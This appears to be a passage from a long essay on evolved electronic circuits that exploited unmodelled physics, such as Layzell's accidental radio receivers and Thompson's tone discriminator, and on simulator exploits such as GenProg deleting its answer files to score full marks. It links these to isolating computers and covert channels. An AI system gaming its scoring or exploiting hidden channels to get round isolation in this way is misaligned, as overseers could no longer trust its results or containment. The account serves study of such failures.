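A radio receiver needs an aerial, a conductor in which passing radio waves produce a small voltage. The copper tracks on Layzell's board served as one. In a *New Scientist* news story, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Graham-Rowe (2002) reports that the researchers traced the effect to one long track after exhaustive testing.

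The circuit also needed an input that drew almost no current (a high input impedance), because a signal picked up in this way can supply hardly any. If the signal can supply one nanoamp, an input resistance of 100 megohms gives 0.1 volts, while one of 1,000 ohms gives a millionth of a volt. The evolved circuits used tracks connected to a programmable switch that was open, or set to "off". An open switch is a gap on a circuit diagram, but on the real board it had an impedance of at least 100 megohms.

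In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the steady part of the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, an instrument that measures electric charge while drawing almost no current, behaves in the same way. Bird and Layzell took this as confirmation of the high impedance. The test shows that the circuits were very sensitive to nearby electric charge, but not where the fluctuating signal came from.

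The word "radio" may also be slightly misleading. If the signal was near 25 kHz, its wavelength was about 12 kilometres. A few metres from the source, a circuit responds mainly to the electric and magnetic fields around the source, because the distance is so short compared with the wavelength. The circuit still receives information through the air, but an engineer trying to block the signal would have to consider those fields.

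Bird told Graham-Rowe that "probably one sudden key mutation" first allowed a circuit to pick up radio frequencies. The score makes this plausible because, in the example above, a circuit that went from amplifying noise to amplifying a fairly steady signal would gain more than two points at once. But the 2002 paper does not trace the circuits' ancestors, so his explanation remains a guess.

### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

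Some of the real oscillators were also sensitive to their surroundings. They stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell attribute this to tiny, brief changes in the supply voltage, which reached the circuit despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive mains filtering.

The oscillators did not need the soldering iron. When the researchers loaded a circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. Disconnecting the iron had disturbed an oscillation that was already running.

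The circuit also failed to start if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original, even though the final settings were the same. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. The circuit may have had both an oscillating state and a silent one. The original order would then have started the oscillation, and a disturbance on the power line could have stopped it, which would fit the episode with the soldering iron.

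A list of the switch settings would therefore not fully describe how to build the circuit. The loading order was the same in every test, so the search did not penalize circuits that depended on it.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports similar experiences from Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA's Ames Research Center that evolved circuits and antennas. Researchers sometimes evolved circuits while the equipment had a fault, such as a bad power wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

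### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell compare the radio circuits with a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed current between them. Threads of iron formed where the current was strongest. The threads conducted better than the solution, so current tended to follow them, and a thread that carried no current dissolved. The total current was limited, so the more one thread carried, the less was left for the others.

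Pask connected some of the electrodes to an output he could observe. When the behaviour improved, he rewarded the device by raising the current limit, which allowed more threads to grow. He did not specify their shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the solution's chemistry all affect how threads grow, so any of these could become an input if it influenced the reward.

In about half a day, Pask trained one device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not given it a microphone. He also grew a device that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity. Bird and Layzell knew of no other device before the evolved radio that had formed its own sensors, and they set out three conditions such devices must meet.

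Layzell's radio circuits are more relevant to isolation than Pask's ear, because Pask was training his device to respond to sound, whereas the radio sensor appeared as a by-product of a different task. The evidence for the radio circuits is also more detailed. Bird and Layzell describe the ear more than 40 years after the demonstration and give no error rate. Bird and colleagues published photographs of a metal thread growing on filter paper in a solution of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid, but they do not report training one to respond to sound.

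Later researchers also used Layzell's approach to search for useful behaviour in a raw material, liquid crystal. *Evolution in Materio* describes a version of the evolvable motherboard whose switches apply voltages to a liquid crystal display. The board has no transistors for the search to connect, apart from those in the switches.

### How the story changed in retelling

Popular accounts usually omit the ten successful oscillators or give them little attention. Graham-Rowe presents the radio as the "clear winner" of the search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that evolution "had not built a traditional oscillator" and had made a radio receiver instead. Salon mentions that a few circuits worked as intended, but it describes a single circuit that became a radio, whereas the 2002 paper refers to "some circuits".

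Other retellings credit the circuits with inventing the radio, as the title of Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) does. The circuits picked up a signal and amplified it, but nobody reports that they could tune to a chosen frequency or extract speech or data, and the score would not have rewarded either. The signals were emissions from running computers, not messages sent to the board. The circuits only received signals, as far as anyone reported, and their outputs went to the measuring equipment by wire.

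Because of an editing mistake, the article by Bird and colleagues originally stated that "we" had provided the aerial and the high impedance in order to create the evolved radio, which made an accidental result sound like a deliberate design. The journal later published a correction that attributes the aerial and the impedance to the circuits.

The score contained no rule about where an oscillation should come from, so the circuit did not break one, although Graham-Rowe writes that it had "cheated" and Salon that it had "hacked the system". The score rewarded amplitude, a frequency near 25 kHz and steadiness over 2 milliseconds, and the radio circuits provided enough of each. Layzell could have kept the scoring formula and tried to block the signals, for instance by putting the board in a metal enclosure. But the computer that ran the search had to stay on during every test and was wired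 to the board, so its signals could still have entered along the cable.

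## Why search uses physical effects that designers exclude

The tone discriminator, the NOT gate that needed an oscilloscope and the radio circuits all broke rules that electronic engineers normally follow. Engineers need those rules because nobody can calculate what a large circuit will do if every part may influence every other part. A search that builds and scores each circuit does not have to calculate its behavior in advance, so it does not need the rules.

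### What the rules exclude

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995), published shortly before Thompson's tone discriminator, explained why the rules exist and what designers lose by following them. People find complex systems hard to design, so they divide the task into parts small enough to solve one at a time. This works only if the parts hardly affect each other. Otherwise, a change to one part could spoil another that was already finished.

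Dividing a design into parts rules out circuits whose function is spread across the whole network. Thompson evolved one such circuit, a slow oscillator, in simulation. The target was 1 kHz, and the search had 100 logic gates, each with a delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds. The best of the initial random networks oscillated at about 18 MHz, and the best of generation 40 at about 4 kHz. Scores were still rising, but the simulation took too much processor time to continue. The final network worked by beating between pulse trains of slightly different frequencies. The beating occurred throughout the network, and a program that searched for self-contained groups of gates found none.

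Engineers also restrict how parts interact, normally letting them pass on only settled 0s and 1s. A ring oscillator breaks this rule because its loop never settles, yet it works. Circuits that use voltages between the levels for 0 and 1 break it too. *Evolution in Materio* shows the output of a Bell Labs project oscillator that ran on an ordinary digital FPGA. The output was a sawtooth between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5, where an engineer would expect a square wave.

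Large designs are also built in layers. One engineer makes gates out of transistors, another makes an adder out of gates, and each works from a simplified description of the layer below. Thompson and colleagues point out that this is safe only if the properties the description leaves out don't affect the final behaviour. The engineer therefore has to suppress those properties in the real hardware. This rules out any circuit that relies on one of them, such as stray capacitance, however well the circuit performs.

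The same paper describes an experiment that relaxed a single restriction on a robot's controller. The robot had two wheels and two sonars, and its task was to avoid the walls of a small arena. A conventional controller would have a timer to measure each echo, a clocked circuit to work out the wheel speeds, and a pulse generator for each motor. The researchers instead let the search choose the clock's frequency and decide which signals had to wait for the clock. The controller received the raw echo pulses, and its outputs drove the motors directly. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well. One of the evolved controllers used 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops, which store one bit each, plus the circuit that generated the clock.

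Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized in *Explorations in design space* that conventional design methods work within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and leave most of it unexplored. The experiments show that some working circuits lie outside those regions, but this doesn't settle whether many of them are better than conventional designs.

### The model and the measured circuit

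A little notation makes the difference between the two methods clearer. Let *x* be a circuit's configuration, *h* the individual chip or board it runs on, and *e* its surroundings, including the temperature, the power supply and any equipment nearby. An engineer predicts behaviour from the configuration alone:

predicted behaviour = *M*(*x*).

What the circuit really does depends on all three:

actual behaviour = *R*(*x*, *h*, *e*).

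The design rules restrict engineers to a set of configurations, *D*, for which *R*(*x*, *h*, *e*) stays close to *M*(*x*) on every chip of the same type and in any environment the manufacturer allows for. Within *D*, engineers can replace most testing with calculation.

If *F* is the fitness function, intrinsic evolution looks for the configuration with the highest value of

*F*(*R*(*x*, *h*₀, *e*₀)),

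where *h*₀ is the chip on the bench and *e*₀ is the surroundings during the tests. Neither *M* nor *D* appears in this expression. Nor does any other chip or any other room, so a circuit gains nothing by being able to work elsewhere.

Inside *D*, the model matches the real circuit, so an engineer would rank the candidates in much the same order as the search does. Outside *D*, the model can be wrong in either direction. If it predicts success and the circuit fails, the search gives the circuit a low score. If it predicts failure and the circuit works, the search keeps a design that an engineer would have rejected on paper. For example, *M*(*x*) for Layzell's first NOT gate was a gate that did nothing, but the circuit worked in *e*₀, which included the oscilloscope.

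Suppose a single mutation changes *x* to *x*′ and the model predicts the same behaviour for both. An engineer would see no reason to prefer either, but the search selects *x*′ if it scores higher on the bench. Among the tone discriminator's ancestors, for example, the first circuit to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its predecessor.

One reason a search can end up outside *D*, even when *D* also contains a good solution, is that unconventional solutions can be more numerous. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and designs, describes an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici with small robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to make such a robot approach a lamp is to let each sensor drive the opposite wheel. Many of the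 evolved robots instead spun towards the light in lopsided loops. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, whereas the textbook method needed a delicate balance that few settings achieved.

The Sussex experimenters also withheld the usual timing components. Thompson's 100 fast cells alone probably could not tell the tones apart within the usual design rules, so any circuit that succeeded had to break those rules. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a search would do if an easy conventional solution were available.

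### The conditions

Bird and Layzell give three conditions for a device to form a new sensor. It must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed role, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus.

Scoring on physical hardware meets the first condition because *h* and *e* then affect the result without anyone having to describe them. The freedom of the parts matters because a circuit can use an effect only if it can connect to it. On Layzell's board, a copper track could act as a wire or an aerial, and a switch could make a connection or act as a very large resistance. Sensitivity depends partly on how the circuit uses its parts. A gate that is fully on or off does not respond to a small disturbance at its input, while a transistor halfway between the two amplifies it.

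Bird and Layzell wrote these conditions for sensors, but the conditions also apply to the grey cells of the tone discriminator, which influenced their neighbours without being wired to them.

Thompson and colleagues add two conditions for the search itself. The search needs many trials, which they call the method's main disadvantage, and a path of gradual changes from the first poor circuits to a good one.

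The tone experiment's settings show how much the search's path matters. Thompson mutated an average of 2.7 bits out of 1,800, so each bit had a 0.0015 probability of changing. Each generation had 49 new circuits and took about 250 seconds to test.

| Particular bits that must change together | Average wait | Time on Thompson's equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 generations | 1 hour |
| 2 | 9,100 generations | 26 days |
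| 3 | 6 million generations | 48 years |

These rough figures ignore recombination and assume that exactly one set of bits works and that the other mutations in the same string do no harm. But they show why search can't realistically find an effect that helps only after three specific changes, while it may find one that helps slightly after a single change within an hour. Thompson's average-voltage score and Layzell's credit for amplitude both rewarded small gains of this kind.

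A step can help the search without raising the score. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a string of two bits that scores 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing 00 to 01 leaves the score at 0 but puts the string one mutation away from success. With hundreds of bits, a population can drift a long way through changes that don't affect the score, so it is less likely to get stuck than a picture of hills and valleys suggests.

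Even with all these conditions in place, half of Layzell's 20 runs never produced an oscillator. In *Metasensor*, a proposal for robots that adapt their own senses, Braccini (2024) argues that sensors evolve in artificial systems only if the designer enables it. Nobody asked for a sensor in the case of the radio circuits, but Layzell had unintentionally enabled one by building a board on which any line could connect to any other and imposing none of the usual limits on the transistors. Braccini adds that researchers have done little work on this since Pask and Thompson, mainly because most robots have no hardware that can physically change.

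### Evolution in raw materials

If this account is right, a search should also be able to use matter that nobody has made into electronic components. *Evolution in Materio* argues for this, and its main experiment repeats the tone task with liquid crystal. The researchers removed a display from its controller and placed it on a board with 64 contacts. The search could connect each contact to one of eight external lines or leave it unconnected, and could choose five voltages between −10 and +10 volts.

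The tones were square waves at 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in quarter-second bursts. The researchers wanted an output below 0.1 volts for the 100 Hz tone and above 0.1 volts for the 5 kHz tone. Each run had a population of 40 and lasted at most 100 generations, so it needed at most 4,000 tests and took under two hours, compared with 250,000 tests in Thompson's search.

Some runs failed, though the paper does not report how many. In a successful run, the output was unstable but low most of the time for the slow tone and high most of the time for the fast one.

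The researchers assume that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors. They think the switches are an unlikely cause because their capacitance, about 20 picofarads, seems too small to matter at such low frequencies. But it could matter if the board had a path of 10 megohms, because the time constant would then be 0.2 milliseconds, one full cycle of the 5 kHz tone. The researchers do not establish whether the board had such a path, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the liquid crystal was responsible.

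A successful configuration also stopped working when the researchers loaded it again later. The behaviour came back if they let the population evolve for another two or three generations. They attributed the failure to instability somewhere in the system. In the notation above, *h* probably changed over time, because a material can carry traces of earlier voltages, and the search had to keep adjusting *x* to match.

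Other groups have tried different materials. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* reports that a team at Durham University used carbon nanotubes in 2014, and EEJournal's *Designless brain-like chips created through artificial evolution* describes a Dutch device made of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across. Its makers do not know exactly how the particles connect, and the method does not require them to. These experimenters wanted the search to use unmodelled physics and chose materials that made this likely. Their results support the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how often it operates by accident.

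### Search in a simulator

Extrinsic evolution replaces the real circuit with a simulation, *S*, and searches for the design *x* with the highest score, *F*(*S*(*x*)). An effect that *S* leaves out cannot change the score, so the search cannot select for it. The method can still work well. Garvie (2020) counts the efficient circuits that John Koza's group evolved in simulation in 1996 among the field's landmarks.

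A search can use any property that the simulator contains. In Thompson's simulated oscillator, each gate had a random delay that stayed the same throughout the experiment. When Thompson and colleagues gave the finished network new random delays, the network performed no better than a random one.

Miller and Hartmann tested this deliberately in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*. They simulated gates that pass on one of two inputs, depending on a third, and then add a random error to the output. In one experiment, each gate's error was fixed for the whole run. The task was to multiply two 2-bit numbers, and circuits that got every answer right scored higher if they used fewer gates. The smallest possible circuit with ideal gates of this type appears to have seven. Some evolved circuits had six because they used the errors as part of the calculation.

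In another experiment, Miller and Hartmann averaged each circuit's score over 15 different sets of errors. Circuits then gained nothing by relying on any single error, and they came to tolerate errors instead. A search can use an effect only if the effect stays much the same from one test to the next.

A simulator also contains mistakes, so a design's score in simulation is the score it would earn in reality plus some error. Because the search looks for the highest simulated score, it tends to return designs with a large error in their favour, especially when solutions that don't rely on the simulator's mistakes are hard to find. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of such designs.

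Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved simulated soft-bodied robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The search arrived at robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision and pushed them back up. This correction added energy to the simulation, which the robots used to vibrate their way across the ground. To prevent this, the team had to raise the minimum body size, add damping and change how the simulator calculated the time step.

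In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but almost at once it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulation therefore recorded no force, and no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

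A third case involves the scoring. GenProg, a system that uses evolutionary search to repair faulty programs, compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. With no answers to compare against, the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

In these cases, the software did something different from what its programmers believed it did, which is the same gap as the one between *M* and *R*. Fixing one error does not necessarily close that gap. When William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best result put every atom at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics. The team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" After the physicists corrected the model,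 the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, such as arithmetic mistakes that give a simulated circuit energy it could not have in reality. It still leaves measurement errors, such as the bias in Thompson's integrator and the aliasing at Bell Labs, and it exposes the search to every physical influence in the room. An engineer who uses a simulator can at least check a result against a more accurate one. Salon reports that the engineers who evolved antennas did this with promising designs before building any, which catches an error unless both simulators share it.

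### How often it happens

Nobody knows what fraction of searches end in an unplanned solution. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in the field, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They believe the most common source of surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select. This is the impression of experienced practitioners, who leave a proper survey to future work. Most of the 32 cases took place in software, so they provide little evidence of how often a circuit comes to depend on its physical surroundings.

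The published record could understate or overstate how often search uses unintended physical effects. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why surprises seldom reach journals. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report, the surprise often has nothing to do with the research question, and papers by convention describe only the final successful experiment. A researcher who finds that a circuit depends on a loose wire will usually fix the wire and start again, so such cases are probably more common than the literature suggests. But the known cases are the striking ones, and nobody collects stories about searches that produced an ordinary circuit.

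Failures are also hard to find, but *Darwin on a chip*, Hori's master's thesis from the University of Twente, reports a possible one. Hori linked eight lightly doped silicon chips at liquid nitrogen temperature and tried to evolve useful behaviour from the connections between them. Early results suggested that the connections might not be powerful enough for a genetic algorithm to use in a straightforward way.

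Even the radio experiment does not show how often search produces radio circuits. If each radio circuit was the final result of one of the ten runs that produced no oscillator, then between two and ten runs, or 10 to 50 per cent of the total, ended in one. But the radio circuits may have been intermediate circuits from runs that later succeeded, in which case the figures give no estimate.

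## How far evolved circuits survive a change of chip, temperature or surroundings

Thompson thought the outstanding problem with unconstrained evolution was that circuits depended on the chip and the room where they evolved. He measured this dependence in the finished tone discriminator by warming and cooling the chip, then moving the circuit to a different part of it.

### A light bulb and an open window

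During the search, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. To test it outside that range, Thompson heated the case to 43.0 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. He later cooled the case to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

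A conventional digital circuit usually behaves identically over its whole temperature range and fails abruptly near the limit, whereas the tone discriminator drifted as it warmed. With the case 12 degrees warmer, the lowest frequency that gave a steady high output had risen from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz, the exact frequency of Thompson's fast tone.

The size of this shift is a small clue to the unidentified timing effect. Gate delays change by only a few per cent over 12 degrees, but the leakage current through silicon roughly doubles with every 10-degree rise. A stray capacitance would discharge through leakage faster in a warm chip, so a short pulse would have the effect of a long one, which matches the error at 43.0 °C. Other effects that depend strongly on temperature could also fit.

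### Moving the circuit

Thompson then loaded the final population of 50 circuits, one at a time, into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original corner lost about 7 per cent of its score, equivalent to the difference between its average outputs for the two tones falling from 5 volts to about 4.65.

Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and after 100 generations it had restored perfect performance. This took 5,000 tests, or about seven hours, compared with two weeks for the original search. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, the circuit that had been best in the new region likewise lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

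A population can therefore survive a move better than its best member. Gordon and Bentley describe a similar effect that Layzell found and called populational fault tolerance, in which another member of the population sometimes still worked after a fault disabled the best circuit. Layzell found that some members still carried descendants of an earlier, quite different design in redundant parts of their bit strings. He was studying faults, not relocation, but this leftover variety could also explain why Thompson's population recovered so quickly.

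The tone discriminator also lost performance on other chips of the same type. Chips from the same production line differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, so a circuit that relies on those properties will behave differently on each chip.

*Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic* (Hilder, 2010) traces such differences between transistors to their atomic structure. Manufacturers add impurity atoms, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts, but they cannot control where each atom ends up. The edges of a chip's features are also slightly rough. If a region of a transistor holds *N* dopant atoms on average, and they land at random, the number typically varies by about √*N* from one transistor to the next. This is 1 per cent for 10,000 atoms and 10 per cent for 100, so the variation matters more as transistors shrink. Hilder expected it to become a major problem for designers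 once transistors were smaller than 50 nanometres. He used a genetic algorithm to look for transistor dimensions that would make ordinary logic circuits less sensitive to the variation.

Layzell's oscillators also depended on individual components. Bird and Layzell report that swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Layzell's first NOT gate worked with new transistors but failed without the oscilloscope, so surviving one kind of change is poor evidence that a circuit will survive another.

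### Modern replications

After Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip, experiments like his became hard to repeat. Xilinx had published the format of the chip's configuration bits, so researchers knew what each bit did. Manufacturers later stopped documenting these formats and began to encrypt the configuration files. In 2015, at a hackers' congress in Hamburg, engineers described the format they had reverse-engineered for the iCE40, a cheap FPGA made by Lattice.

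In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used this description to evolve circuits on the iCE40. They limited the search to a column of 96 logic blocks with no clock. Each block could receive signals from at most two of its eight neighbours and compute one logic function.

They first measured how much supposedly identical boards differ. They designed an oscillator by hand that passed a signal through all the blocks in sequence, and loaded it onto four boards. They let the boards reach their normal operating temperature in an ordinary room, then measured the oscillator's frequency on each.

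| Board | Frequency | Difference from board 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 MHz | |
| 2 | 9.912 MHz | +409 kHz (4.3%) |
| 3 | 9.538 MHz | +35 kHz (0.4%) |
| 4 | 9.365 MHz | −138 kHz (1.5%) |

The fastest board ran almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. If the signal goes round all 96 blocks once per cycle, the average delay per block is about 1.1 nanoseconds on board 1, and the boards differ by up to about 0.06 nanoseconds per block. A clocked circuit has enough margin to tolerate this difference.

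The researchers then evolved an oscillator, using a population of 50 circuits for 100 generations. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the score was highest when the count matched the target. The best circuit's output stayed high most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals. Its frequency missed the target by up to 100 Hz even on the board where it evolved.

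The circuit produced no measurable output on two other boards and oscillated at 30 ± 5 kHz on a third. Whitley and colleagues modelled the task on an earlier circuit of Thompson's with a period of one millisecond, so the target was presumably 1 kHz, about a thirtieth of the frequency on the third board.

The hand-designed oscillator ran on all four boards and kept its frequency to within a few per cent. The evolved one may have been so sensitive to delays that a change of a few per cent stopped it, or it may have depended on some other property that varies between boards. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

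Temperature had a large but reversible effect. When the researchers heated the original board to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit resumed its usual behaviour after the board cooled. When they refrigerated the board to 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until it warmed to near its normal operating temperature.

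These results point in the same direction as Thompson's, but they concern one evolved circuit that was already unsteady. They do not show what share of evolved circuits would fail on another board, or how large a temperature change an average one could tolerate. Thompson's steadier circuit lost only 7 per cent of its score when he moved it, but he moved it only within the same chip.

The dependence on individual boards also slowed the research. A circuit's score on one board might not hold on another, so the researchers could not share the work among several boards. Loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds. At that speed, loading alone would take ten days for the 250,000 candidates in Thompson's original search.

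*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a method that allows over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. If those approaches took 3.5 seconds per circuit, loading the same number of candidates would take less than two hours. The researchers used the method to repeat Thompson's experiment as closely as the iCE40 allowed, and they evolved a working tone discriminator. Thompson's result therefore did not depend on a peculiarity of one discontinued chip family. The search procedure also worked on another manufacturer's hardware, although an individual circuit may not work on another board. Whitley returned to the subject in a 2024 Indiana University dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*.

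### Evolving circuits that tolerate change

If circuits become fragile because the search tests them under one set of conditions, varying the conditions should make them more robust. Thompson proposed this in his first paper on the tone discriminator. He planned to use about ten chips of the same type, from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary within the permitted range. Each candidate circuit would run on all the chips at once, so the extra tests would take no extra time, and its score would depend on how well it worked on all of them.

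In the notation of the previous section, the search would then look for the configuration *x* with the highest value of, for example,

(1/*n*) Σ *F*(*R*(*x*, *h*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)),

where *h*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are the *i*th chip and its surroundings. An effect that exists on only one of ten chips can now improve only a tenth of the total. The experimenter can be stricter and use the lowest of the ten scores instead of the average, in which case an effect that helps on one chip usually adds nothing.

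Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, took this approach further using equipment he called the Evolvatron. According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed the conditions that affected the tone discriminator, which he called its operational envelope: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, the chip's packaging, the electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. He then took the final population from the original experiment and continued evolving it on five FPGAs kept at the limits of this envelope.

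Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley conclude that the search and the chip's architecture together favoured circuits that generalise, but they give no error rates. They also point out that a similar approach failed when Miller applied it to input test cases. Varying the conditions therefore does not guarantee that a circuit will work in untested ones. Thompson and Layzell (2000) continued this research in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

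Researchers have used the same idea to make circuits work both in simulation and on hardware. John Koza's group evolved circuits in a simulator set to exactly 27 °C, so the score did not favour designs that would work at other temperatures. Adrian Stoica and his colleagues found that transistor circuits evolved on the chip sometimes failed in the simulator. They therefore tested some circuits of each generation on the chip and others in the simulator, a method they called mixtrinsic evolution. This discourages designs that depend on a quirk of either the chip or the simulator. The group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to find physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

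A circuit may also acquire some robustness without any special tests. Thompson argued that evolutionary algorithms tend to settle on designs that most single mutations do not harm, which could protect them against faults that resemble mutations. He examined a robot controller whose behaviour depended on a table in memory. Each bit of the table came from one bit of the candidate's string, so a memory bit stuck at 0 or 1 had much the same effect as a mutation. The evolved controller tolerated such faults quite well, but Thompson had no baseline for a statistical comparison because he could not easily produce equally good controllers by another method. Warming a chip alters every cell at once, so tolerance of single mutations may offer little protection against it.

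### What tests under varied conditions can miss

Thompson warned that he could not expose a circuit to every combination of conditions. His envelope has seven conditions, so even with just two settings for each there are 2⁷, or 128, combinations, and five chips can cover only five at a time. Tests at the extremes also provide little evidence about the middle of the range unless the circuit's behaviour changes smoothly. Engineers can often assume smooth changes in a conventional design, but a circuit with free-running loops can have several modes of operation and may switch between them at some intermediate temperature.

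Success on the chips used in the search is poor evidence that a circuit will work on others, because the search selected it for working on those particular chips. A fair test needs many chips that were not used in the search. A circuit that fails on 45 per cent of all chips would still work on five chips picked at random about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. For ten chips, the failure rate that gives the same one in twenty chance is 26 per cent. To bring that rate down to 1 per cent, an engineer would have to test about 300 chips with no failures.

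A larger gap is that these tests can miss a circuit's dependence on conditions that stay the same in every test. If ten chips in one laboratory all receive radio signals from the same computer, a circuit that needs those signals could score well on all ten, and the search would favour it as if it were robust. Testing on more chips and at more temperatures would not expose this dependence.

To expose a circuit's dependence on its surroundings, the experimenter has to think of changing them. Thompson's envelope includes "electronic surroundings", but the experimenter still has to decide which equipment to switch off or move. Whitley and colleagues write that earlier circuits came to depend on humidity and on being near FM radio stations, though they give no measurements of either effect. A soldering iron on the next bench stopped one of Layzell's oscillators, and few experimenters would have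 listed that influence beforehand. The tests cover only the influences somebody has listed, which is the same difficulty Lampson had with covert channels.

### Circuits that stay on one machine

A configuration that depends on one chip's stray properties may work less well on other chips, or not at all, and engineers would have to repeat part of the search on each one. Adapting a circuit to a new chip took seven hours in Thompson's test. At that rate, adapting it to a thousand chips one after another would take more than nine months. Engineers could save time by adapting many chips in parallel, but each would need its own test equipment. Manufacturers need designs that work on every chip they sell, which is one reason simulation became the more common approach in this field.

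None of this hinders a circuit that stays on the chip where it evolved. The tone discriminator was fragile by an engineer's standards, but on its own chip it made no visible errors at any temperature it had been exposed to during the search. An isolated computer stays in one place, usually with a filtered power supply and a steady temperature. These precautions can help preserve the conditions that a fragile effect depends on. Tests on a duplicate machine may miss the effect, because the duplicate has different stray properties.

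However, a solution can stop working even if it stays on the same hardware. Kuyucu (2010), in *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, describes circuits evolved on real hardware as guaranteed to work, but warns that evolving digital circuits this way can cause reliability problems. The liquid crystal configuration that failed on reloading was still on its original equipment. A circuit's operating conditions also change as components age and engineers replace power supplies or move nearby machines.

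A search that continues after such a change may find a new solution, as it did with the liquid crystal. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has tried to use this to repair electronics in extreme environments. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) heated reconfigurable circuits until they failed, then restored their function at up to 280 °C by evolving new configurations on the hot chip. The search must keep working, so the equipment that scores the circuits must also tolerate the heat or sit somewhere cooler.

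Operators could try to disrupt an unknown physical effect by changing a machine's temperature, supply voltage or components. If the search had finished, a single change could disable a fragile solution for as long as the new conditions lasted. If the search was still running and receiving scores, repeated changes would resemble Thompson's robustness experiment, and the search could come to favour solutions that tolerate them.

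## What automated chip design now leaves open to the search

In most automated chip design today, the search does not test its candidates on physical chips. A factory needs roughly three months to turn a finished design into silicon, so a search that waited for new chips in each of Thompson's 5,000 generations would take about 1,250 years. Software scores the candidates in a model instead, and the factory makes only the final design. FPGAs avoid the delay, but engineers normally program them with tools that enforce the usual design rules.

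### Placing the blocks of a chip

AlphaChip, a Google system, decides where to place a chip's large blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. It uses reinforcement learning, receiving a score for each finished layout and adjusting its later choices to raise the score. Software calculates the score from the layout, mainly using estimates of how long and how crowded the wires will be. AlphaChip can move the macros but cannot change the circuit. Conventional tools then place the smaller cells, route the wires and run the usual checks.

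Researchers disagree about how good the layouts are. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's reply to its critics, counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of the company's AI processors (TPUs), 15 in another and 25 in a third called Trillium. It says the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they scored better than human experts' layouts. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised to cover the trained model that Google released in August 2024) reports that simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip with far less computing. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

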